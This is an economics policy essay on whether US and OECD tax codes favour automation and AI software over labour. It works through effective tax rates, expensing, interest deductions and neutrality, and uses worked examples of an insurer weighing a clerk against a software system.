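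Lower taxes on labor would reduce one reason to automate, but less so if consumption taxes replace them. Suppose wages are $60 of every $100 of national income, and a 30 percent tax on them raises $18. If people spend $90, a consumption tax that takes 20 percent of that spending, equal to 25 percent of pre-tax prices, raises the same $18. The clerk no longer pays tax on wages, but now needs $52,500 to buy what $42,000 bought before. If the clerk's pay adjusts to keep the same standard of living, the insurer's cost falls from $60,000 to $52,500, and software at $50,000 is still cheaper. The insurer's cost falls only because people who live on profits and savings now pay part of the tax.

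Replacing labor taxes with taxes on capital could impede automation, which Georgieva also warned against. Suppose software would cost $40,000 without taxes, less than the clerk's $42,000. If the government abolished taxes on wages and instead taxed the normal return on machines, raising the software's cost by 15 percent to $46,000, the insurer would keep the clerk.

A tax on the software developer's rents would avoid this. A developer that already charges the most profitable price has no reason to raise it when the government takes a share of the profit. Higher corporate taxes like those ITEP lists would also avoid it if companies could deduct the full cost of investments immediately but could not deduct interest. Otherwise, these taxes could make ordinary machines more expensive.

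## Whether tax codes burden labor more than capital

Many supporters of automation taxes, and some who would move taxes away from labor, believe governments tax work more heavily than machines. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes Brookings authors who describe capital income as "already taxed more lightly than labor." The Tax Foundation replies that US law gives automation no advantage. It points out that firms can fully deduct wages but have traditionally had to spread deductions for equipment over several years.

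The Tax Foundation compares how the profit tax treats a dollar of wages and a dollar of equipment, while its opponents compare all the taxes on a worker's pay with all the taxes on what a machine earns. A country can treat wages and equipment alike in its profit tax and still collect far more from the worker than from the machine's owners, and the United States has come close to doing this since July 2025.

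### US tax rates from the 1990s to 2018

Acemoglu and colleagues put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 percent. They started with the 15.3 percent payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10 percent. They calculated the income tax for people below the top 5 percent of earners, because most jobs at risk of automation are in the middle of the pay scale. Employers also provide tax-free health insurance and pensions, but workers value these at only about 65 cents on the dollar, so the estimate counts the other 35 cents as a tax.

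Their higher figure, 33.5 percent, includes the public support that people lose when they take a job. The government spends about $4,900 a year on a person out of work, or roughly 8 percent of what an average worker costs.

For capital, they calculated the tax that a firm and its investors would pay on a new asset over its life. They did this separately for equipment, software and buildings, for different legal forms of business, and for investments funded by owners' money or loans. They then weighted the results by how much firms invest in each way. Because many corporations pay less than the statutory rate, they used the tax that corporations actually paid as a share of profits. That share fell from 35 percent in 2000 to 17.5 percent in 2018.

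By these calculations, the effective rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform, while the rate on labor hardly changed. About half of that fall came from more generous depreciation allowances. From 2002 Congress let firms deduct 30 percent of the cost of new equipment at once, and later 50 percent. For a little over a year from September 2010, and again from 2018, they could deduct the full cost. Buildings benefited much less. They had once been taxed at a lower rate than equipment, but by 2018 their rate was higher.

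The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, had published higher tax rates on capital in 2014. It used the corporate tax rate set by law and left out the extra first-year deductions because Congress might not renew them. In his comment on the paper, Eric Zwick pointed out that an early deduction lowers a company's tax bill this year but raises it in later years, so a rate based on the tax paid in a year of generous deductions may be too low. He also doubted that capital taxes were much lighter than in the early 1980s, when firms received a tax credit for investment as well as fast depreciation. But he accepted that the tax burden on capital had fallen over time.

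### What the July 2025 law changed

The 5 percent rate did not last. Under the 2017 reform, the share of an equipment purchase that firms could deduct immediately fell to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent at the start of 2025, and it would have reached zero in 2027. From 2022, firms also had to spread their deductions for research costs over five years.

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act reversed both changes. Firms can again immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment and software acquired after January 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *From TCJA to OBBBA*. This time the rule has no expiry date, which removes CBO's reason for leaving such deductions out. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) cites an official estimate that the rule will cost the government about $363 billion over ten years. Steptoe's *Summary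 of Significant Provisions of the One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) explains that firms can also deduct the cost of domestic research immediately but must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years.

The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) compares the new rules with those in force at the start of 2025. It includes the taxes that shareholders and lenders pay in its rates, and assumes that corporations use their usual mix of equity and debt.

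| Corporate investment | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Off-the-shelf software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Factory buildings | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health-care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

Research has a negative rate because firms receive a tax credit for it on top of the deduction. The rate for factory buildings is calculated as if the new rule will continue indefinitely, but the Tax Foundation notes that the rule is temporary. Equipment has a slightly higher rate than software because regulated electric utilities cannot expense some of their equipment.

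The claim that the tax code favors machines over labor was weaker for software in early 2025 than it is now. The tax rate on an off-the-shelf program was then only about 5 percentage points below Acemoglu and colleagues' figure of 25.5 percent for labor. When the MIT Stone Center repeated their figure of 5 percent for software and equipment in October 2026, it was roughly right again, but only because Congress had changed the law.

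The last row of the table is relevant to the Mercatus Center's complaint that the tax code penalizes retraining. Before the law passed, firms could already deduct spending on firm-specific skills immediately, so they faced a much higher tax rate on buying software than on teaching staff to use the company's own systems. The two rates are now equal. The estimate does not cover general education, which a worker could take to another employer.

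The law helped workers too. Brookings attributes the law's medium-term boost to the economy largely to lower taxes on both capital and labor. But the law mainly extended personal income tax cuts that had been in force since 2018. For a single American on average pay, the labor tax wedge fell by only 0.09 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, to 30 percent.

### Equal deductions and unequal taxes

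The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* says that letting companies deduct investments immediately is "equal treatment, not a handout." This is correct for most equipment, as far as the profit tax goes.

However, the government still collects $18,000 in payroll and income taxes from the $60,000 that the insurer spends on the clerk and deducts. The equivalent tax for software is on what the owners earn by investing in it, at a marginal rate of 1.8 percent.

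In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel addresses part of this objection. He accepts that employers pay payroll tax on workers and not on machines, but says economists generally expect workers to bear that tax through lower pay. If workers bear all of it, the tax lowers the clerk's pay without making software more attractive to the insurer.

A tax code can burden labor heavily without favoring automation. The size of each effect depends on how people respond when their take-home pay falls. If nearly everyone keeps working, workers can bear the tax through lower wages. If some people leave work or refuse jobs, employers have to pay more, and machines become more competitive. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people work less when they keep less of their pay, so employers bear part of the tax. A minimum wage can also stop an employer from passing the tax on to workers through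 lower wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on US state corporate taxes which found that workers bear 35 percent of the cost. If that is true of corporate taxes generally, part of what is counted as a tax on capital falls on labor, and people who live on wages pay an even larger share of the total than the official categories show.

### Why the estimates differ

How a firm finances an investment affects the effective tax rate on it more than almost anything else. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the rate on corporate software at 7.8 percent when the owners use their own money and −23.3 percent when the firm borrows. If investors want a 6 percent return after tax, the software has to earn about 6.5 percent before tax when the owners fund it and 4.9 percent when the firm borrows. Borrowing lowers the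 rate because the firm deducts the interest and most of the people who receive it pay no tax on it, often because they hold the loan through a retirement account.

This subsidy could be important for AI because, as Georgieva pointed out, the largest data-center companies borrow heavily. A company can generally deduct interest only up to 30 percent of its earnings, but the July 2025 law lets companies deduct more by defining earnings more generously.

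Estimates also differ in how they treat the taxes that shareholders pay. *The Turing Trap* (2022) argues that US law favors capital because the top federal tax rate in 2021 was 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains. This comparison leaves out the tax the company has already paid. At the 21 percent corporate rate, a company pays $21 on $100 of profit, and the shareholder pays 20 percent of the remaining $79, or $15.80. The total of $36.80 is almost the same as the $37 of tax on $100 of wages, before payroll tax.

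Many shareholders pay much less than that. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) explains that an owner who never sells can pass the shares to heirs, and nobody pays income tax on the gain. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that US households directly held only 37 percent of corporate stock in 2018, and assume the rest was in funds or accounts that owed no further tax. The total is therefore closer to $21 for much of the stock.

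The $36.80 also applies only to economic rent, because expensing cancels the company's part of the tax on an ordinary investment. An average rate combines the tax on rent with the tax on ordinary investments. In Brollo and colleagues' figures for advanced economies, the average rate on labor is almost 10 points higher than the rate on capital, while a US worker's 30 percent rate is about 28 points above the marginal rate on software. Average rates are more useful for showing who funds the government than for predicting whether a firm will buy another machine.

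An average tax rate is the right one to use for the worker, even though the machine's rate is marginal, because the insurer is deciding whether to employ a clerk at all. The relevant tax is therefore what the insurer and the clerk pay on the whole salary. The tax on the clerk's last dollar of pay would matter more if the insurer were deciding whether to offer overtime.

The Congressional Research Service does not list property taxes among the taxes on business investment that its model covers. Including them would raise the model's tax rates for offices and factories more than for software.

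Counting social security contributions as a tax can overstate the burden on labor, since workers may value the benefits they get in return. Income tax makes up 15.4 points of the 30 percent wedge for an average American worker, and contributions make up the other 14.6. If workers valued the benefits as highly as cash, only the 15.4 percent would be a burden, still far above the 1.8 percent on software. In Germany, excluding contributions would reduce the wedge from 49.3 to 14.2 percent.

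The labor tax wedge and the marginal effective tax rate on capital have different bases, so equal percentages would not mean equal taxes. The wedge is a share of everything the employer pays, while the marginal effective tax rate is a share of the return on a machine, which is only part of what the machine costs to use. By Acemoglu and colleagues' figures, software loses about 23.4 percent of its value a year. If investors also want a 4 percent return, an untaxed program has to bring in 27.4 percent of its price each year. A 20 percent tax on the return raises that to 28.4 percent, increasing the yearly cost by less than 4 percent. A 20 percent wedge raises the cost of giving a worker the same take-home pay by 25 percent. This comparison leaves out any tax on the pay of the people who wrote the program.

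### Why revenue shares do not show tax rates

Capital taxes make up about 15 percent of government revenue in the OECD, according to Adrian Brown. That share could be low because governments tax capital lightly or because the tax base is small.

According to CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026), US wages and salaries came to 42.3 percent of GDP in 2025 and domestic corporate profits to 11.3 percent. A government that taxed both at 25 percent would collect 10.6 percent of GDP from wages and 2.8 percent from profits, so profits would supply about a fifth of the total. If a consumption tax also brought in a third of all revenue, the profit tax would supply only 14 percent. That is close to Brown's figure, even though wages and profits are taxed at the same rate.

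If the government raised the tax rate on profits to 35 percent and left the rate on wages at 25 percent, profits would still supply only 27 percent of the combined revenue. The tax code would burden profits more than labor, even though most of the revenue came from labor.

Revenue shares also depend on how one labels each tax. Korinek and Lockwood attribute three quarters of US federal revenue to labor. They count payroll taxes, which bring in about 36 percent of revenue, and roughly four fifths of the personal income tax, which brings in about 49 percent in total. Those four fifths include tax on retirement income, some of which is a return on savings. The other fifth, nearly 10 percent of federal revenue, comes from business and investment income. Counting only the corporate tax as a tax on capital would leave it out.

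### Where the claim holds outside the United States

Taxes on labor have been rising in most rich countries. For a single worker on average pay, the tax wedge rose in 24 of the 38 OECD countries in 2025, fell in 11 and stayed the same in three, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD's *Overview* puts the average at 35.1 percent. The average has risen four times in a row but is still slightly lower than in 2000.

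The OECD's *Corporate effective tax rates* covers 105 countries and territories. Their average marginal tax rate on business investment was 20 percent in 2025, down from 23.7 percent in 2017 but up from 18.3 percent in 2022. In three quarters of them, the rate was no higher than 24.3 percent. The labor tax wedge exceeds 24.3 percent in 33 of the 38 OECD countries, so most OECD countries probably tax labor more heavily than ordinary investment. This conclusion is safest for Belgium, Germany and France, where the wedge is between 47 and 53 percent.

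These figures are not perfectly comparable. The OECD's corporate rates leave out the taxes that shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains, while the wedge includes the worker's own income tax. But the OECD divides the tax by the after-tax return, which gives a higher rate than the Congressional Research Service's method of dividing by the pre-tax return. If a machine earns $8 before tax and its owners keep $6, the rate is 33 percent by the OECD's method and 25 percent by the Congressional Research Service's, which would also turn 24.3 percent into about 20 percent.

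The gap can also change quickly, as four countries showed in 2025:

| Country | Labor tax wedge | Change from 2024, in points | Change in marginal rate on investment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 35.8% | −0.41 | +10.2 |
| Italy | 45.8% | −1.21 | +10.1 |
| New Zealand | 20.8% | +0.03 | −7.8 |
| United States | 30.0% | −0.09 | −6.6 |

Denmark and Italy made investment less attractive relative to hiring, while New Zealand and the United States made it more attractive. New Zealand's labor tax wedge is close to the average marginal tax rate on investment across the 105 places, so a country with a similar wedge and average corporate taxes would have almost no gap between the two.

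In Colombia the gap is reversed. A single worker on average pay has a labor tax wedge of zero, while the tax rate on profitable corporate investments is in the higher part of the OECD's range, which has a median of 22.2 percent. One reason is that Colombian firms must deduct software costs slowly. But Colombian workers and employers also make compulsory payments for pensions, health care and workplace insurance, which the OECD does not count as taxes. Counting them would shrink the reversal and might eliminate it. Chile, with a wedge of 7.5 percent, may be another exception, since only about a quarter of the 105 places have a marginal tax rate on investment that low.

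The claim that tax codes burden labor more than capital is most doubtful internationally for software. In the middle half of the 105 places, the marginal rate on purchased software ranges from about 8 to 40 percent, compared with 2.1 to 13.8 percent for buildings. Some governments let firms deduct the cost of software only very slowly, and Botswana does not let them deduct it at all. Mexico also has slow deductions for software and a labor tax wedge of only 21.7 percent, so it may tax software more heavily than labor.

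In the United States, labor is taxed at a higher rate than software and most equipment, whether firms borrow or use their owners' money, and whether or not social security contributions count as taxes. For an office building, the answer depends on how the tax on labor is measured. The marginal rate on a building financed with the owners' money is 26.8 percent, which is below the OECD's 30 percent for an average worker but above Acemoglu and colleagues' 25.5 percent for labor. If contributions do not count as taxes, the rate on labor is well below the rate on such a building. When a company pays out profits above a normal return to shareholders in the top tax bracket, the combined federal tax on those profits is about as high as the top income tax on wages.

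## What neutral tax treatment of automation would require

A government could respond to the gap between the taxes on labor and on software by taxing software more or labor less. It could also leave both alone, on the grounds that the price of software already includes taxes on the people who wrote it. Each of these policies is neutral under some definition, and the example below follows one purchase through the tax code to show how the definitions differ. The figures are invented, except for the US profit tax rate of 21 percent.

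### What a machine costs after tax

Suppose the insurer can buy a claims-handling system, hardware and software together, for $180,000. The system loses 20 percent of its value a year, so the insurer spends $36,000 a year to keep it up to date. The owners want a return of 8 percent, or $14,400. Without taxes, the user cost of the system is therefore $50,400 a year.

The profit tax affects this cost twice. Deductions and credits lower what the insurer really pays for the system, but the tax then takes part of what the system earns. Economists multiply the user cost by a tax factor that combines the two effects:

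(1 − τz − c) / (1 − τ)

Here τ is the profit tax rate, c is any tax credit per dollar invested, and z is the present value (the worth in today's money) of the deductions for each dollar invested. The top of the fraction is what the insurer pays for a dollar's worth of equipment after tax savings, and the bottom is what it keeps of each dollar the equipment brings in. Acemoglu and colleagues use the same formula without the credit, building on 1967 work by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson.

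If the insurer deducts a fifth of the price at the end of each of five years and discounts future money at 8 percent, z is about 0.80. The factor is then (1 − 0.21 × 0.80) / 0.79, or about 1.054, so the profit tax raises the cost of the system by 5.4 percent. Other rules give very different results:

| Tax treatment | z | Tax factor | Yearly cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deduction at all | 0 | 1.27 | $63,800 |
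| Equal deductions over five years | 0.80 | 1.054 | $53,100 |
| Expensing | 1 | 1 | $50,400 |
| Expensing and a 10% credit | 1 | 0.87 | $44,000 |

The government pays part of the insurer's costs through the credit. The calculation assumes that the insurer still deducts the full $180,000. If the law made it subtract the $18,000 credit from the price before taking the deduction, the factor would be 0.90.

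A credit and a faster deduction work differently, as Eric Zwick pointed out in his comment on Acemoglu and colleagues' paper. Expensing changes only the timing of deductions, so its value depends on interest rates. At an interest rate of 3 percent instead of 8, moving from five-year deductions to expensing would lower the tax factor by only about 0.02. A 10 percent credit is worth 10 cents on the dollar at any interest rate.

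Actual deduction schedules usually fall between equal installments and expensing. For a machine that US law treats as lasting ten years, the ordinary rules let a firm deduct 10 percent of the price in the first year, 18 percent in the second and 14.4 percent in the third, with smaller amounts later. At an 8 percent discount rate, that schedule gives a factor of about 1.08, compared with 1.09 if the firm spread the deductions evenly.

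### Interest on top of expensing

If the insurer borrows to buy the system and deducts both the interest and the full price, the factor of 1 no longer describes its cost. Expensing already exempts the system's normal return from tax. Interest is the part of that return paid to the lender, so deducting it exempts the same income a second time.

For example, a firm that buys a $100 machine with a one-year life deducts the price at once and saves $21 in tax, so it borrows only $79. At 8 percent interest, it owes the lender $85.32 a year later. Deducting the $6.32 of interest saves it another $1.33. The firm therefore needs about $84 after tax to repay the loan, so the machine has to bring in only $106.32. The firm can thus pay a lender 8 percent on a machine that returns 6.32 percent, because the government subsidizes the difference.

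For the $180,000 system, full debt financing would cut the yearly cost from $50,400 to about $47,400. The government recovers some of the subsidy if lenders pay tax on their interest. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the effective tax rate on such a machine is roughly the lenders' tax rate minus the firm's. They estimate that lenders to large US corporations pay an average tax rate of about 16.8 percent. With a 21 percent profit tax, that leaves a subsidy of about 4 percent of the return. The subsidy is larger when the lender is a tax-exempt fund.

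A country can avoid the double exemption and keep the interest deduction. Korinek and Lockwood describe a profit tax that exempts the normal return through deductions for depreciation and interest. If firms deduct a machine's price only as fast as the machine wears out, also deducting the interest exempts the normal return once. But this works only for the part of the price that the firm borrows. A firm that uses its owners' money has no interest to deduct, so it still pays tax on the normal return unless the law gives it a similar deduction.

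### Adding the clerk's taxes

The insurer deducts the clerk's wages in the year it pays them, so the profit tax doesn't change the cost of the clerk, just as it doesn't change the cost of an expensed machine.

Payroll and income taxes also raise the cost of employing the clerk. With a tax wedge of 30 percent, the insurer pays $60,000 for the clerk to take home $42,000. The expensed system costs $50,400, so the insurer buys it. If labor were untaxed and the system's price stayed the same, the clerk would cost $42,000 for the same take-home pay and would keep the job.

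Slower deductions would be very unlikely to reverse the decision. The tax factor would have to rise to 1.19 for the system to cost as much as the clerk. At an 8 percent discount rate, that would require spreading the deductions over more than 40 years, even though the system loses most of its value in five.

As before, all of this assumes that workers do not bear payroll taxes through lower wages.

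### When the machine was itself built by taxed labor

A good objection to comparing $143 with $120 is that the people who write the software, assemble the computers and mine the metals in them also pay taxes on their wages. As in the earlier example of software at $55,000 a year, the strength of the objection depends on how much of the price goes to taxed labor.

Here, the insurer would buy the system even without taxes if more than $100,000 of the $180,000 goes to taxed labor, counting wages at every earlier stage of production. If less than that goes to labor and the rest is rent for the seller, the clerk loses the job because of taxes.

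The same reasoning gives a general rule. If w is the labor tax wedge and s is the share of a machine's price that goes to labor taxed at that rate, the tax factor that leaves a firm's choice as it would be without taxes is:

(1 − ws) / (1 − w)

| Share of the price that goes to taxed labor | Tax factor that leaves the choice unchanged |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.21 |
| 25% | 1.32 |
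| 0% | 1.43 |

Expensing, which gives a factor of 1, is neutral for a machine made entirely by taxed labor, but too generous for any other machine as long as employers bear the taxes on labor. With a profit tax of 21 percent, the factor cannot rise above 1.27 even if the law allows no deductions, so the profit tax alone could not offset a 30 percent wedge for a machine with little labor in its price.

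The objection is also weaker if the people who build the machine pay much less tax than the people it replaces. It is weaker too for a country that imports the system, because the taxes on a foreign programmer's pay go to a foreign government. The country as a whole therefore spends the full $180,000 on the system, including any tax. Its own clerk costs it only $42,000 a year, because the other $18,000 stays in the country as tax revenue.

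### Three meanings of neutrality

When economists call a tax system neutral, they may mean that it treats all investments equally, that it does not tax the marginal investment, or that it taxes labor and capital equally.

Brollo and colleagues call a tax system neutral if it treats all investments equally, but the common tax rate can be high or low. If firms buy assets with their owners' money and deduct each one exactly as fast as it loses value, the tax rate on every asset equals the profit tax rate, which is 21 percent in the example. If firms deduct the full cost of every asset immediately, the rate is zero. Both systems are neutral, but a machine is cheaper under the second.

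The Tax Foundation prefers a system that does not tax the marginal investment. Its tax economist Watson argues in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* that an investor who earns only the normal return is no better off, because that return just covers the cost of investing. Expensing removes the tax on the normal return within the firm, but shareholders may still pay tax on their dividends and gains. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the effective tax rate on an expensed machine that a corporation buys with shareholders' money equals the shareholders' own tax rate. To remove all tax on the marginal machine, a government would also have to exempt savers.

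Acemoglu and colleagues find that taxing labor and capital equally is best only under specific conditions, such as when the supplies of both respond equally to taxes and nothing else keeps employment too low. They think the second condition fails, so they would tax labor less than capital.

Equal tax rates would still leave the system cheaper than the clerk. A 30 percent tax on the system's return would raise its yearly cost only to about $56,600. The government would have to tax the return at 60 percent to raise the system's cost by the same proportion as the wedge raises the clerk's.

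Consider a country that lets firms expense software, spreads deductions for buildings over many years and has a labor tax wedge of 30 percent. The same reform can bring it closer to one kind of neutrality and take it further from another:

| Reform | Equal treatment of investments | No tax on the marginal investment | Equal taxes on labor and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread deductions for software | Closer | Further away | Closer |
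| Let firms expense buildings | Closer | Closer | Further away |
| Cut payroll taxes | No change | No change | Closer |
| End subsidies that push the rate on software below zero | Closer | Closer | Closer |

A government can meet all three standards only if it stops taxing work. If the tax rate on the marginal machine is zero, taxing labor at the same rate means not taxing it at all. The government would then have to raise its revenue from rents and other sources that do not reduce what an hour of work can buy, which rules out a general consumption tax. Any country that needs more revenue than those sources provide has to give up one of the standards.

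This is why people who say they want neutral taxes can disagree about expensing. But they should agree that a government should not pay firms to buy machines unless the machines bring benefits to others that the firms would ignore. Georgieva's advice not to favor automation excessively fits most easily with that position.

### When firms rent AI

The insurer may pay an AI company a monthly subscription, or a fee for each claim a model processes, instead of buying a system. It would normally deduct these fees in the year they arise, as it does with wages. The tax factor on the fees is then 1, regardless of the depreciation rules.

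If the legislature ended expensing, the change would affect the insurer only through the price of the service. Suppose the insurer pays $50,400 a year, 40 percent of which covers the provider's chips and data centers. If the provider had to spread its deductions over five years and passed on the entire extra cost, the fee would rise by about $1,080, or roughly 2 percent, while the cost of the clerk would stay at $60,000.

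For the company that owns the data center, expensing $10 billion of chips is worth about $423 million more than deducting their cost over five years, at a discount rate of 8 percent. The owner may also borrow and deduct the interest. In October, Georgieva said the largest data-center companies accounted for 10 percent of new investment-grade bonds, those that rating agencies consider relatively safe, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier. A tax code that combines expensing with interest deductions therefore subsidizes AI mainly where providers build capacity, rather than where a manager decides whether to keep a clerk.

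Political proposals increasingly concern the owners too. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel describe Senator Ron Wyden's plan to limit tax benefits for new data centers and add an excise tax. Removing a benefit that pushes the tax factor below 1 would be consistent with all three kinds of neutrality. An excise tax on a data center whose factor was already 1 would suit only people who want capital taxed more like labor. Gordon and Patel complain that people are debating which tax to choose before they have answered more basic questions.

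According to *Taxing AI Necessary To Compensate Displaced Workers* (Sangeetha G, 2026), India has given a 21-year tax holiday to companies that use Indian data center services. A holiday from profit tax is a crude way to encourage investment because, unlike expensing, it exempts economic rent along with the normal return.

Renting also weakens a government's control over automation at home. If a country makes firms deduct the cost of purchased software slowly, a firm can subscribe instead and deduct the fee at once. If the provider is abroad, the country's depreciation rules do not apply to its data centers. Brollo and colleagues' comparison of countries covers software that firms purchase, so a country that appears in it to discourage automation may do little to discourage a firm that rents.

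VAT can matter more to a subscriber than depreciation. If a country exempts insurance from VAT, its insurers charge customers no VAT but, unlike most firms, cannot reclaim the VAT they pay suppliers. With 20 percent VAT, the $50,400 service would cost the insurer $60,480, slightly more than the clerk, whose wages carry no VAT. The exemption would act as an unintended tax on automation. The IMF's VAT proposals, which Lawder reported, would remove the exemption, and the insurer would then switch to the AI service.

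### What each reform would fix and cost

Ending a credit is the simplest reform. In the example, it would raise the system's yearly cost from $44,000 to $50,400 and save the government $18,000 when the insurer buys the system. It would not save this clerk's job, because the system would still be cheaper. Ending the credit would save jobs only where a machine would cost between $60,000 and about $68,700 a year without it, because the credit makes those machines cheaper than a clerk.

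There are good reasons for some credits. In the discussion published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, the economist James Poterba noted that investment in equipment may spread new technology to other firms, and that low taxes on software may make up for the difficulty of patenting it. He could not quantify either benefit. A government that ends every credit may therefore lose some investment worth subsidizing.

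Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*, a summary of the 2020 paper, emphasizes reducing bonus depreciation, the US rule that lets firms deduct much of an investment at once. Reducing it corrects less than ending a credit, moving the tax factor in the example from 1 to about 1.05. It also raises the cost of machines that help workers as well as those that replace them. Much of the revenue is temporary, because firms still take the remaining deductions in later years.

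Limiting interest deductions removes the subsidy for firms that borrow to buy assets they also expense. It raises the yearly cost of the debt-financed system from about $47,400 to $50,400 and ends the advantage of borrowing over using the owners' money. In countries without expensing, however, the interest deduction offsets part of the tax that results from slow depreciation, so removing the deduction would make an ordinary machine cost more than it would without taxes. Firms that borrowed under the old rules would also lose deductions they had counted on.

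Cutting payroll taxes is the only one of these reforms that would save the clerk's job in the example, and it works whether the insurer buys, borrows for or rents the software. To match the system's $50,400, the government would have to cut its taxes on the clerk from $18,000 to $8,400, and it could hardly cut them for this clerk alone. Suppose 100 people have the same pay and the software could replace five of them. With the cut, the government would collect $8,400 from all 100 instead of $18,000 from each of the other 95. It would lose $870,000 a year, or $174,000 for each job saved, before counting unemployment benefits or any new jobs the five might find.

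If the software could replace 30 of the 100, the cost would fall to $14,000 a job. A broad cut is poor value when automation threatens few workers, but becomes much better value as that number rises. Brollo and colleagues suspect that broad cuts are too expensive and suggest targeting particular workers instead, through tax credits for low earners or for employers who create jobs. A credit paid to workers reduces automation only if it also lowers what employers have to pay, which they say tends to happen in the United States. US firms have relabeled existing positions as new jobs to qualify for employer credits.

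A tax on layoffs would not require identifying the right workers or machines. Brollo and colleagues mention it as a way to charge firms for the unemployment benefits that their layoffs cost everyone else. It would apply equally to an insurer that bought a system and one that subscribed to a service. But firms may hire fewer people if they expect to pay for dismissing them. Brollo and colleagues warn that such taxes can lower productivity.

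The comparison of clerk and machine leaves out a tax penalty on training, which equal treatment would correct. If a firm cannot deduct a $20,000 course, it pays the full price out of taxed profit, and the tax factor is 1.27, much higher than for a machine with slow deductions. If it can deduct the course immediately, the after-tax cost is $15,800 and the factor is 1. US law now lets firms deduct only some kinds of training, and Watson would extend this to every kind. Muresianu, also writing for the Tax Foundation, thinks in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* that reforming the tax treatment of training is justified however AI develops.

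The reform would cost the government $4,200 for each such course, including courses that firms would have paid for anyway. It would help only workers whose employers want to train them, and a firm may hesitate to pay for skills that the worker could take to a competitor. Workers who pay for their own courses face a larger obstacle, because the government taxes the higher wages that result. Acemoglu and colleagues find that when people can choose how much to invest in their skills, heavy labor taxes do more damage and the best labor tax rate is even lower.

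| Reform | Change in the example | What it corrects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the 10% credit | System: $44,000 to $50,400 a year | Subsidy for buying machines | May end investment that benefits others |
| End interest deductions on expensed assets | System bought with a loan: $47,400 to $50,400 a year | Subsidy for borrowing | Penalizes machines if the country lacks expensing |
| Cut payroll taxes | Clerk: $60,000 to $50,400 a year | Higher tax on labor than on machines | Loses revenue on workers no machine threatens |
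| Let firms deduct all training | Course: $20,000 to $15,800 after tax | Penalty on teaching new skills | Helps only workers whose employers train them |

In the same discussion, Daron Acemoglu suggested that if an automation tax is impractical, governments should reduce excessive subsidies to capital and cut payroll taxes. Reducing the subsidies would not pay for much of a payroll tax cut. Suppose the insurer has one system for every ten clerks and spends $36,000 a year updating it. Ending a 10 percent credit on that spending would raise $3,600, enough to cut payroll taxes by $360 per clerk. Making each clerk as cheap as the software would take a cut of $9,600. A government that wanted to close the gap by cutting taxes on labor would have to find most of the money elsewhere, for example by taxing rents or consumption.

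## Whether tax breaks lead firms to replace workers

In the examples so far, the insurer replaces its clerk as soon as software becomes cheaper. A real firm might do the same, or it might keep the clerk, lower its prices and need more staff to serve the new customers. Most of the evidence on what firms do comes from two US tax breaks that let them deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

Studies of this question have conflicting results. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior* (Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, 2019) found that employment rose most in places where bonus depreciation did most to lower the cost of equipment. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) found the same for factories. But *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine‐Task Jobs* (Tuzel and Zhang, 2021) studied a tax break for small firms and found fewer people in routine jobs but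 no significant change in total employment.

### Counties that gained more and less from bonus depreciation

Because a nationwide tax break is available to all firms, researchers have to compare firms that gain a lot from it with firms that gain a little. Bonus depreciation lets firms take deductions earlier, so it is worth most for equipment they would otherwise have to deduct slowly.

If a tax break lets a firm deduct a share b of the price of equipment at once, it adds b(1 − z₀) per dollar spent to the present value of the firm's deductions, where z₀ is the present value of the ordinary deductions for each dollar. If b is 50 percent and the profit tax is 35 percent, the firm saves an extra 1.75 cents per dollar on equipment with a z₀ of 0.9 and 3.5 cents on equipment with a z₀ of 0.8.

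Garrett and colleagues identified the third of industries with the slowest tax deductions for equipment. Hotels and restaurants employ a third of the workers in this group, and manufacturing, retail and health care together employ another 40 percent. They then calculated the share of each US county's workers in these industries in 2001, the year before bonus depreciation began. In New Jersey, the share was 16 percent in Hunterdon County and 56 percent in Atlantic County.

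Before 2002, employment followed similar paths in counties with high and low shares. After that, it grew faster where the share was high. Over the following decade, the tax break raised employment by an average of 2.1 percent more in a county three-quarters of the way up the ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. The comparison accounts for shocks to particular states and industries and competition from Chinese and Mexican imports. As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison with industries that own mostly buildings and intellectual property, assets that did not qualify for the break, and found no effect.

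The employment gain came by 2005 and did not grow afterward, even though Congress brought bonus depreciation back in 2008 after letting it lapse. Total earnings also rose at first, but that gain had almost disappeared by 2012. Earnings per worker were 0.5 percent lower on average, perhaps because people worked fewer hours or the new jobs paid less. In the local industries most prone to automation, employment rose especially fast at first and then fell faster than elsewhere after 2006.

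Garrett and colleagues suggest that firms first saw the tax break as temporary and used it to replace aging machines or make planned purchases sooner. After 2008, firms may have expected it to last and reorganized production to rely more on machines. This explanation fits the timing, but the data do not show what firms expected.

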